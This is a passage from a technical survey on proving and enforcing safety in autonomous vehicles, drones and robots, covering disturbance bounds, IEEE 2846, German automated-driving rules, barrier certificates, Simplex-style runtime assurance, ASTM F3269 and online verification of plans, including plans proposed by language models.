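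For pedestrians, the physical limit is too loose to use. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from a car's path and may set off at top speed without warning. The car reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and must stop by the time the pedestrian reaches its path. The table uses pedestrian speeds from published studies that the engineering association IEEE (2022) collected in an overview of its standard on driving assumptions.

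| Assumed top speed of the pedestrian | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed at which the car can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4 m/s (running) | 0.16 s | 1.3 km/h |
| 4.0 m/s (jogging) | 0.50 s | 8.6 km/h |
| 1.8 m/s (walking) | 1.11 s | 22 km/h |

If a car's disturbance bounds allowed for any pedestrian suddenly sprinting into the road, the car couldn't use a street with a pavement. The designer therefore has to exclude some things that people are physically able to do, and knowing the physical limits doesn't help with choosing which.

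### IEEE 2846

The main attempt to settle these bounds for road traffic is IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). Under the standard, designers should plan for behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview explains the idea with the example of human drivers, who don't expect every pedestrian on the pavement to jump into the road.

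The standard's working group went through a set of common driving situations. For each type of road user in each situation, it asked which features of that road user's motion could create a danger, and turned each relevant feature into an inequality. The overview gives these examples:

| Situation | What the designer must bound |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside another road user | Sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time |
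| Driving between two road users | For the one behind: hardest acceleration, weakest braking and response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Speed, rate of turning and response time |
| Oncoming road user whose path may cross the car's | Hardest acceleration, weakest braking and drift within the lane |
| Junction with everyone in view | Hardest and weakest braking, rate of turning and response time |
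| Junction with hidden road users | Hardest braking, rate of turning, and forward and sideways acceleration |

For car following, the list reduces to one inequality, β(t) ≤ β_max, where β is the lead car's deceleration. The standard requires the designer to set β_max but doesn't give a value. A company that assumes 6 m/s² and one that assumes 10 m/s² both meet this requirement, and each has to justify its choice.

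The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't determine the number either, because it sets no minimum rate. Drivers run into stationary lorries at a measurable rate, so on a literal reading a lead car that stops almost instantly is foreseeable. IEEE 2846 leaves open the numbers that mostly determine the amount of risk, although the overview claims it is the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. This is reasonable because driving habits, roads and weather differ between places, and a single value would be too strict in some and too lax in others.

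The IEEE working group also leaves perception and prediction errors out of scope, and states that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A designer who follows the standard still needs a separate bound on sensor error.

Two later documents add to the standard. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice (IEEE, 2025), explains how to choose the missing values. It covers identifying the relevant situation and road users, updating the assumptions as the situation develops, and validating them by checking the safety model's output against performance goals. For example, a designer might raise the assumed sideways speed of a pedestrian who turns to face the road. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the amendment IEEE 2846a-2025 adds situations and types of road user, and its approved draft went on sale that month.

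The same report lists the eight companies with an active vote in the working group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies probably have the best data on how people drive near automated cars, but they benefit commercially from bounds that let their cars drive less cautiously.

### Braking figures in the law

The 2022 overview cites two braking figures as legal precedents for such bounds. It attributes the assumption that vehicles in front decelerate at no more than 10 m/s² to German rules. It also quotes the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which treats a braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

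Neither figure is a legal limit on the lead car. The UN figure applies to braking by the automated car itself. The same regulation sets no braking figure for the car in front, but it requires the system to avoid a collision even if that car brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in too closely.

The overview dates from January 2022, before Germany completed its ordinance on autonomous vehicles, so its German figure may come from an earlier draft. The technical annex of the final ordinance contains no such limit and refers instead to the general traffic rules, under which drivers must normally be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The annex does mention 10 m/s², but as an example of how quickly the automated car's own brakes build up force.

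German law does set bounds for other situations, requiring an automated car to avoid pedestrians who cross at up to 7 km/h (1.9 m/s) and cyclists who cross at up to 25 km/h. The pedestrian limit covers walking but not jogging.

The most detailed rule concerns a slower car that cuts in ahead. In the February 2022 draft, *Drucksache 86/22* in the Bundestag's archive, the automated car must avoid a collision if

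time to collision ≥ v_rel/(2a) + τ/2 + τ_r

Here v_rel is the automated car's closing speed, a is its braking rate, τ is the time its brakes need to reach that rate, and τ_r is its reaction time. The draft sets a at 6 m/s², τ at 0.3 seconds and τ_r at 0.1 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the automated car must cope with any cut-in that leaves it at least 1.64 seconds. If it carries standing passengers, a is only 2.4 m/s² and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds. The final ordinance keeps these values.

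If the other driver cuts in later than the bound allows, the law no longer requires the automated car to avoid the collision, but the car must still brake to reduce the harm.

The formula has two weaknesses. It uses only the closing speed, so it assumes that the other car keeps its speed after cutting in. It also sets the same requirement in all weather. A car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² on a wet road would meet it only at closing speeds below about 3 km/h, so its operational design domain would probably have to exclude such roads.

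### What the choice of limit changes

In the earlier car-following example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the follower reacts in half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s². The gap it needs depends heavily on the assumed limit on the lead car's braking. The table shows this gap, how many 4.5-metre cars a lane can carry, and what happens if the lead car actually brakes at 10 m/s².

| Assumed limit for the lead car | Gap needed | Cars per hour | Collision speed if the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² |
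|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 39.6 m | 2,450 | 62 km/h |
| 8 m/s² | 58.4 m | 1,720 | 38 km/h |
| 10 m/s² | 69.6 m | 1,460 | No collision |
| Stops dead | 114.6 m | 910 | No collision |

The proofs behind all four rows are equally valid. Choosing a bound of 6 instead of 10 lets the road carry about two-thirds more traffic, but a full emergency stop by the lead car then causes a serious crash.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, 2019) argues that even a carefully chosen limit is not enough. Weast worked at Intel, whose subsidiary Mobileye developed the RSS model used in this calculation. The RSS formula treats each car's braking rate as a fixed number. The paper points out that the rate depends on the vehicle, the road surface and the slope, and can change during a stop. Allowing for the worst combination can make a car impractically cautious,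 and in some situations no guarantee is possible.

On a 6% downhill slope, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s², and the gap needed rises from 69.6 to 80 metres. If the lead car stops on dry road while the follower brakes on a wet stretch at only 3 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 136 metres.

One reply is that the limits can vary with road conditions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different values on wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues went further and divided the operational design domain into many small parts, such as "dry and level" or "wet and downhill", each with its own limits and proof. The car then needs long gaps only where conditions require them. The remaining uncertainty is whether it has recognised its current conditions correctly.

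This is an improvement, but recognising the conditions is hard, and the car has to do it early. Suppose rain reduces the braking limits to 3 m/s² for the follower and 6 m/s² for the lead car. The follower then needs a gap of 106 metres. If it was 69.6 metres behind and drops back at 2 m/s, it takes 18 seconds to reach the new gap and has no guarantee until then. To keep its guarantee throughout, it would have to know about the wet road 18 seconds before reaching it.

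### What measurements can support

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to supply the values that IEEE 2846 leaves unspecified. They used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings include 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, identified the situations it was in, and recorded the motion of the road users around it. They took the largest value in each category as the bound.

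These are the results for road users beside the car:

| | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,416 | 73 | 92 | 2,832 |
| Highest sideways speed (m/s) | 0.22 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| Highest sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.18 |

If the second row were literally true, cyclists would never move sideways towards a car. This shows the problem with using the largest observed value as a bound. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the next cyclist has up to a 1 in 74 chance of exceeding the largest value among these 73, so a busy car would meet such a cyclist within days.

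The pedestrian bound of 0.22 m/s covers only people whose paths aren't expected to cross the car's. Those who step into the road fall into another category with its own bounds, so the 0.22 m/s bound is useful only if the car can tell in advance which pedestrians will stay on the pavement.

An engineer can estimate how often a bound fails by choosing the bound first and then counting exceedances in new data. Suppose exceedances occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. So if N hours pass without an exceedance, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N per hour. One exceedance raises this limit to about 4.7/N.

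Three hours without an exceedance therefore show only that the rate is probably below one per hour. Showing that it is probably below one per million hours would take three million hours without an exceedance. The rule also fails if the engineer sets the bound at the largest value in the same data, because then nothing in the data can exceed it. An engineer can use Certad and colleagues' recordings to propose a bound, but needs other recordings to test it.

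As with conformal prediction, the data must come from the conditions in which the car will drive. If fifty cars record the same pile-up, their recordings count as one event.

An exceedance may not cause an accident, because the follower may have more room than it needs at that moment. But the proof doesn't guarantee that extra room, so an engineer who wants to claim a low accident rate has to estimate separately how often exceedances lead to accidents.

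### Certifying a system from samples

An engineer can also skip the bound and work directly from recorded disturbances. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems whose equations are known. Its "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, a system that passes the procedure stays safe for a given number of steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The ε allows for rare disturbances that cause a failure, and the δ allows for recorded disturbances that are unrepresentative.

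One of their methods adapts the barrier certificate. The program looks for a function h that is zero or negative at every unsafe state the system could enter in one step, and that satisfies

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γ h(x)

at every safe state x, for a constant γ between 0 and 1. If h is positive now, it is then positive after the next step too, so the system is still safe. A worst-case proof needs this inequality for every d in D, which may be impossible if D is large. Wu and colleagues require it only for the M disturbances in the sample, and then calculate how likely a new disturbance is to break it.

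In the lane-keeping example, the controller halves the car's distance from the centre in each step, and the car must stay within 0.3 metres of the centre. From anywhere inside that limit, a gust that moves the car by up to 0.15 metres can't push it out. Suppose an engineer measures 1,000 gusts and each moves the car by less than 0.15 metres. By the 3/N rule, at most 0.3% of gusts are stronger, with 95% confidence. Over 100 steps, the probability of meeting at least one stronger gust could still be as high as 26%. Lowering this upper bound to 1% would take about 30,000 measured gusts, all within the 0.15-metre limit.

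That calculation assumes the engineer chose the barrier h before seeing the data. If a program fits h to the sample, it needs more data, because a flexible function can fit every recorded gust and still fail on the next one. Wu and colleagues calculate how much more with three tools from learning theory: VC dimension, scenario optimisation and Rademacher complexity. VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is. If h is a weighted sum of fixed terms, its VC dimension in this problem is at most the number of weights.

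The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of the disturbance, but the method assumes that every disturbance is drawn independently from the same distribution. It therefore doesn't cover correlated disturbances, such as a steady wind or a driver's continued braking during an emergency stop.

### Limiting the damage

A disturbance that exceeds its bound doesn't always cause a failure. In the car-following example, suppose the follower keeps the 39.6-metre gap, which assumes the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and the lead car then brakes at 10 m/s². The proof assumes the follower brakes at 5 m/s², but on a dry road it can probably brake harder. If it reaches 7.2 m/s², it stops in time.

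Designers can plan for this kind of gradual failure. *Input-to-state safety* describes how far a system can leave its safe set when a disturbance pushes it. Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026), in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, use the following definition. The safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. If the disturbance never exceeds δ, a system that starts in the larger set

h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0

must stay there, where γ is now an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. A slightly stronger disturbance therefore causes only a slightly larger violation.

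A controller can achieve this without knowing δ in advance. For a system x' = a(x) + B(x)u + E(x)d, it chooses commands that satisfy

∇h · (a + Bu) ≥ −α(h) + ‖∇h · E‖²/ε

The robust barrier condition described earlier subtracts the worst-case effect of a disturbance with a known bound. The condition here instead uses an extra safety term, ‖∇h · E‖²/ε, whose strength the designer sets through ε. A disturbance of size δ can lower h at a rate of at most ‖∇h · E‖δ, which is never more than ‖∇h · E‖²/ε + εδ²/4. The safety term cancels the first part of this sum, which leaves only εδ²/4 to push the system out of the safe set.

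Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall while a current pushes it towards it. Its distance from the wall is x, so h = x − 1, and its motion follows x' = u + d. With α(h) = 2h and ε = 2.5, the controller must choose u ≥ −2h + 0.4. A current of 0.4 m/s can't push the robot past the 1-metre line. A current of 0.6 m/s can push it at most 10 centimetres past, and the general formula gives a slightly more cautious bound of 11 centimetres.

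The violation stays small only while the motors are strong enough to match the current. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, a current of 1 m/s pushes it 30 centimetres past the line, but a current of 1.2 m/s eventually carries it into the wall. The general theory avoids this case by assuming that commands can be arbitrarily large.

The effect of a disturbance is also easier to limit when the controller could cancel the disturbance directly, as in this example. Cohen and colleagues call such disturbances matched. A sideways gust on a quadrotor is unmatched, because the quadrotor has to tilt before it can push back. For certain classes of system, they construct h step by step to account for this delay, and demonstrate the method in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor.

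Whether a small violation matters depends on the requirement. Falling ten centimetres short of a required 1-metre gap is harmless, but if the limit is g = 0, the same violation is a collision. Input-to-state safety is therefore most useful when the designer sets the limit some distance before the real danger.

### Assumptions inside the specification

Specifications often have the form "if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system meets its requirement". In ordinary temporal logic, such a formula is true whenever the "if" part is false. Suppose a delivery robot's specification is "if the corridor is always clear, the battery always stays above 20%". If someone blocks the corridor for one second, the robot can let its battery run flat and still satisfy the specification.

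*Robust linear temporal logic* addresses this with five truth values instead of two. For "always p", they are, from best to worst:

1. p holds at every step.
2. p fails at first but eventually holds for good.
3. p keeps failing and keeps becoming true again.
4. p holds at some steps but eventually fails for good.
5. p never holds.

An "if A then B" formula is fully true only when B's value is at least as good as A's. If the corridor is blocked once and then stays clear, A has the second-best value, so for the formula to be fully true, the battery must stay above 20% from some point on. Anevlavis (2022), in *A mithrilian approach to safety and robustness of autonomous cyber-physical systems*, describes the aim as ensuring that small deviations from the assumptions lead to at most small violations of the specification.

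The extra truth values make verification slower. To check a formula of length n, a program builds an automaton whose size can grow in proportion to 2^n for ordinary linear temporal logic (about 1,000 when n = 10). The earlier limit for the robust version was 5^n (about 9.8 million). Anevlavis reduced it to 3^n (about 59,000) for a large part of the logic and built a verification program, Evrostos, for that part.

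This logic measures violations by how they are spread over time, not by how serious they are. A car that crashes only once gets the second-best value for "always avoid a collision". The logic suits requirements whose violations a system can recover from, such as keeping a battery charged or returning to a lane.

### Detecting a broken assumption

A machine can check some assumptions as it runs by comparing its motion with what its model predicts. In the lane-keeping example, x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + d(k), so a monitor can calculate each gust d(k) as x(k+1) − 0.5x(k) and raise an alarm if it exceeds 0.1 metres.

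Because of sensor error, the monitor must either raise some false alarms or miss some gusts above the permitted 0.1 metres. If each position measurement is wrong by up to 0.01 metres, the calculated gust is wrong by up to 0.015 metres. Setting the alarm at 0.115 metres prevents false alarms, but the monitor can then miss gusts of up to 0.13 metres. If the alarm is lowered to 0.085 metres, the monitor catches every gust above 0.1 metres but sometimes reacts to permitted gusts as weak as 0.07 metres.

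The monitor also detects an excessive gust only after it has moved the car, so the car needs enough room to stay within its limit after the first one. Under permitted gusts, the car stays within 0.2 metres of the centre. From that distance, a single gust of 0.2 metres, twice the bound, takes it exactly to its limit of 0.3 metres, so it has just enough room. A second gust of that strength could push it past the limit, so the monitor has one step to trigger a response.

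This method gives much less warning for the lead car's braking limit. The lead car may stay within the assumed limit for years and exceed it in its first emergency stop. A monitor can watch for conditions that make the assumption doubtful, such as rain, a steep slope or a pedestrian turning towards the road. The designer can also calculate the required gap for several limits in advance. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² when the assumed limit was 6, a follower that was 60 metres behind still has a guarantee under the higher limit, but one that was 50 metres behind does not.

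### The last flight of Ingenuity

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter landed on Mars with the Perseverance rover in 2021. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so the helicopter had to fly without a pilot. It measured its horizontal motion by tracking pebbles and other ground features with a downward-facing camera. Engineers designed this system for flat ground with plenty of visible texture.

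The helicopter survived an early navigation fault on its sixth flight, in May 2021. It lost a single camera image, and every later image carried the wrong time. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, as it corrected for errors that didn't exist. Its designers had built in a large tolerance for timing errors, and it landed safely about 5 metres from its target.

On its 72nd flight, in January 2024, Ingenuity rose 12 metres above steep sand ripples with few visible features. It began its descent after 19 seconds, and after 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped transmitting. That December, investigators from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and AeroVironment reported that about 20 seconds into the flight, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter most likely came down with a high sideways speed, hit the slope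 of a ripple and tipped over. The sudden rotation overloaded the spinning blades, and all four broke.

The investigators had to reconstruct the accident from limited data, so they are less certain about what happened after touchdown than about the loss of visual tracking. That loss broke a basic assumption of the design, and software could have detected it by counting the features in each image. But detection alone would not have saved the helicopter, because it still had to land, and without the camera it could estimate its sideways speed only from inertial sensors, whose errors build up over time.

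## How is the guarantee enforced while the system runs?

An alarm helps only if the machine can still act safely when the alarm sounds. Designers therefore prepare a simple backup controller, prove that it works from a known set of states, and make the machine switch to it before leaving that set. They can then also use a main controller that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network.

### The Simplex architecture

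This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha in 2001. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used the architecture in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars.

A complex controller normally runs the machine, while a decision module monitors the state and can switch control to a backup controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the recoverable states as those from which the backup keeps the machine within its limits from then on. The proof about the backup covers every recoverable state, however the machine got there. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the complex controller does, as long as the decision module switches to the backup while the state is still recoverable.

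The balancing robot from earlier, whose lean doubles in each step, shows how this works. With motors that correct up to 2 degrees and gusts of up to 0.5, its robust safe set runs from −1.5 to 1.5 degrees. The backup tries to cancel the doubled lean, using the motors' full strength if necessary. In each step, a safety filter does the following:

1. It reads the current lean and the command the complex controller proposes.
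2. It predicts the next lean under that command for the worst gust in each direction.
3. If every predicted lean is between −1.5 and 1.5 degrees, it passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command instead.

At a lean of 1.2 degrees, the results are:

| Proposed command | Possible lean after one step | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −1.8 |
| −1.4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.4 |
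| −1.0 | 0.9 to 1.9 | −2.0 (backup), giving −0.1 to 0.9 |

Simplex switches completely to the backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with filters that intervene gradually, such as those based on barrier functions. In the last row, such a filter would send −1.4, the safe command closest to the proposed one.

### Why the state never leaves the safe set

The proof is by induction. Suppose the state is in the robust safe set at step k. If the proposed command passes the test, the next state is in the set for every allowed disturbance, because that is what the test checks. If the command fails, the backup takes over and keeps the state in the set from anywhere inside it. Either way, the state is in the set at step k + 1, so a state that starts in the set stays there forever. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller, which could be badly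 trained or even under an attacker's control.

It does depend on four other conditions:

- **A valid starting state.** If someone switches the robot on at a lean of 1.6 degrees, gusts within the bound can make it fall whatever the filter does.
- **A bounded disturbance.** At 1.5 degrees, a gust of 0.6 leaves the robot at 1.6, outside the set.
- **A correct state estimate.** If the sensor reads 1.1 degrees when the lean is 1.2, the filter accepts a command of −1.2, and a gust can then take the robot to 1.7. If the designer knows that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.1 degrees, the filter can test every lean from 1.0 to 1.2 and reject that command.
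- **A fast enough monitor.** If the filter misses one step at 1.2 degrees and the complex controller sends 0, the lean can reach 2.9 degrees. No command can then prevent a fall.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses the last condition, that the decision module and backup must run correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either of them therefore removes the protection. *S3A* describes a version that puts both on a separate chip from the processor that runs the complex controller.

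Instead of proving the backup safe in advance, a system can check each backup plan while it runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach because many good controllers are hard to verify beforehand. The system stores a backup plan it has already checked. It accepts a new command only if it can find and check another safe plan starting from wherever that command might lead. Otherwise, it carries out the stored plan. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

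*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same induction for road vehicles. A car follows an optimistic plan only while it also has a safe fallback for everything other road users might do. The fallback must end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the car may reach the end of the fallback with no safe action left.

### ASTM F3269-21

The standards organisation ASTM International has adapted this architecture for aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The practice is mainly for drones but can also apply to crewed aircraft. A manufacturer can use a "complex function" that hasn't gone through aviation's usual development process, such as a machine-learning autopilot or a part from the car industry, as long as other components keep its behaviour within limits.

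| Component | Task | Must meet the required assurance level? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft | No |
| Input manager | Rejects or marks invalid data and checks that measurements are consistent with each other | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and selects which function is in control | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one function | Yes |
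| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | Yes |

The required level depends on how much harm a failure of the complex function could cause. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the practice, explain that each protecting component needs the level the complex function would otherwise have needed, which may be level A, the strictest. Even at level A, a switch and a fixed recovery manoeuvre are much easier to check than a neural network.

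The ASTM practice sets two boundaries for the aircraft. When it crosses the inner one, the trigger threshold, the monitor activates a recovery function. That function may return control once the aircraft is back inside the threshold, or it may stay in control. The aircraft must never cross the outer boundary, called the predefined bounds. If it does, the whole protection system has failed. For the balancing robot, the outer boundary is a lean of 3 degrees, but the filter has to act to keep the lean within 1.5 degrees.

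The space between the boundaries must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres, climbs at up to 5 m/s, and can accelerate up or down at 2 m/s². Detection and switching take 0.4 seconds. At full speed, the drone rises 2 metres before the recovery starts and another 6.25 metres before it stops climbing, so a fixed threshold can be no higher than 111.75 metres. If the threshold varies with the climb rate, it can be just 1.4 metres below the limit for a drone rising at 1 m/s, even if the complex function accelerates the drone upwards during the delay. The practice allows both kinds of threshold but warns that a varying one may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

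The designer also has to work out where the protection applies:

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of operating conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor works. If a drone's only recovery function works in winds up to 15 m/s and its only monitor needs satellite navigation, the drone may fly only when the wind is no stronger than 15 m/s and satellite navigation is available. For conditions in which no monitor or no recovery function works, Nagarajan and colleagues say designers can add the missing one or prohibit flight.

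F3269-21 does not prescribe a method for computing these sets. A proof of robust satisfaction is one way to justify a D_RF. The practice also requires the designer to account for delays and to detect failures in the protecting components. It recommends, but does not require, keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and preventing rapid switching between functions.

ASTM's main example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, in which the complex function is the human pilot. A pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness, so when a crash is imminent, an autopilot takes over. It rolls the aircraft and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of terrain.

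### Checking a car's plans as it drives

Road vehicles meet too many situations for anyone to verify them all in advance. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) therefore proposes checking each planned trajectory during the drive. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already demonstrated this kind of check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

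In 2020, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), published a version fast enough to run while the car is driving. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the software calculates every movement that other road users could make within the traffic rules over the next three to six seconds. The car may follow a route only if it avoids all these movements and an emergency manoeuvre is available. To save time, the software uses simplified models in which road users can move more freely than in reality, so it overestimates the area they could reach.

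The team tested the software in simulations built from data recorded on drives in Munich. TUM reports that the software prevented accidents without reducing driving performance, but gives no figure for how often the car needed its emergency manoeuvre.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a later system from the same university, does report intervention rates. It prompts a language model, GPT-4o, for its three best driving actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". A program translates each action into temporal logic and checks it with reachability analysis. The car takes the first action that passes, or brakes hard if none does.

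Tests of the system covered three simulated motorway settings, with 30 six-second runs in each. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the settings. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without formal verification.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Steps with emergency braking | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – | 95–117 m |
| Check against the most likely movements of other cars | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% | 94–114 m |
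| Check against all their possible movements | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 86–114 m |
| Same check, plus traffic rules | 100% | 25.8–26.9% | 70–86 m |

Predicting only the most likely movements did not prevent every collision, and in the lightest traffic it led to more collisions than DiLu had. Checking all possible movements prevented every collision and needed emergency braking about as often, but it made the car brake abruptly without good reason more often.

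Most of the lost distance came from the traffic rules. In many runs, the controlled car started closer to the car ahead than the rules allow, so it spent the first few steps braking. These runs also lack the valid starting state that the induction requires.

This is one reason the absence of collisions is a test result rather than a proof. The 90 runs with the third method total nine minutes of driving. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin, Illing and Althoff used a stronger version of its "slower" command.

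The check itself can also wrongly accept an action. The program overestimates where other cars can go, which is cautious, but it also overestimates where its own car can go. It accepts an action if this second set never becomes empty, even though the real car may be unable to reach any state in it. A planner therefore still has to find an actual trajectory, with a verified fallback in case it can't.

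The check took 0.033 seconds on average, well within the 0.2 seconds between decisions. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds. A simulation can be paused for that long, but a real car would have to rely on its fallback in the meantime. A much smaller model running locally still took 0.67 seconds, also longer than the time between decisions.

### Choosing among several backups

A weak backup controller restricts even an excellent main controller. In the earlier car-following example at 30 m/s, the follower needs a gap of 69.6 metres if its backup brakes at 5 m/s², but only 32.4 metres if the backup can brake at 8 m/s². With the weaker backup, the filter enforces the 69.6-metre gap even if the main controller could brake harder, because the proof covers only the backup.

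*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by using several backups. Its wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of its path. One backup drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of positions and headings than the other, which drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster on average.

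Before the robot runs, a program computes the states from which each of the robot's two backup controllers can recover, with separate results for different path curvatures. The computation took about 100 minutes for one backup. While driving, the robot looks up the results for the curve ahead and accepts a command if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, it switches to the backup that passed in the previous step.

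In a test of two backup controllers that can take over from a robot's main controller, the main controller's steering was reversed. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres from the path in 4,000 simulated runs, which used the same equations as the proof. Looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. Having both backups available gave the main controller slightly more freedom, since the robot was on average 0.44 metres off the path when a backup took over, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one.

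On the real robot, looking one step ahead failed badly. The table shows the largest deviation in tests on circular paths:

| Steps ahead | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 5 | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 10 | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot didn't move as predicted. Lengthening the horizon made the backup take over earlier, which compensated for these effects. But Jäger and colleagues found a suitable horizon by experiment, so the result on the real robot isn't a guarantee. They suggest including slip and delays in the advance calculation instead.

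At ten steps, the robot also broke the 1-metre limit in 3 of 43 interventions when it had both backups, compared with none of 86 when it had a single backup. The violations happened when it switched directly to the faster backup.

A horizon of twelve steps was used to protect a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run.

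Over 81,749 control cycles, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per cycle on average and 4.13 at worst, out of 50 available. Its slowest run took almost 150 times as long as the average, so the measurements alone don't establish an upper limit on its running time.

### Filters for tasks with a goal

A filter that only prevents crashes can let a robot stop forever without finishing its task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a small drone that had to reach a worksite within 50 time steps, avoid obstacles, fetch a key before passing through any doors, and keep returning to a wood store and a saw. The main controller only tried to reach the worksite. The drone stayed safe but got stuck when the filter only prevented crashes, and it completed the task when the filter enforced the whole specification.

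This second kind of filter accepts an action only if the drone could still satisfy the whole specification afterwards, but it can let the drone postpone a goal forever. Suppose a robot is next to its charger and must eventually plug itself in. At each step, it can plug in or wait. If it waits, it can still plug in at the next step, so both actions have the same value. A controller that always picks an action with the highest value can therefore wait forever, and the filter will accept this choice at every step.

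A deadline prevents endless postponement. If the robot must be plugged in within ten steps, the filter overrides the controller when it tries to wait at the last opportunity, because waiting then would make the task impossible. So and colleagues prove that their filter guarantees the specification if every "until" and "eventually" has a time limit. This result doesn't cover the drone's full task, because the requirement to keep returning to the wood store and saw has no time limit. When the controller is free to choose its own actions, So and colleagues avoid postponement by having it achieve the best possible margin in the fewest steps.

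The model used by So and colleagues is x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t)), where a is the action. It contains no disturbance, so none of these results establishes robust satisfaction. In wind, a drone that waits until the last moment might miss its deadline, so the filter would have to calculate the last safe moment under the worst wind. They leave the extension to games against an opponent for future work.

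### What the protection costs

A filter often intervenes when nothing would have gone wrong. In the balancing example, it rejects a command of −1.0 at a lean of 1.2 degrees because the strongest gust would take the robot to 1.9 degrees. If gusts of every strength up to the limit are equally likely, the robot would have stayed in the safe set 60% of the time under that command. Better information about the disturbance can reduce these interventions, but only if the designer can trust it as much as the rest of the proof.

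*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting both a system's collision rate and how often it uses its fallbacks, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful. The fallback rate doesn't separate needless interventions from necessary ones. Engineers could estimate how many were needless by replaying each intervention in simulation without the filter.

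Near the edge of the safe set, a filter may also switch on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. A designer can prevent this by returning control only once the state is well inside the set. Another option is to blend the two commands:

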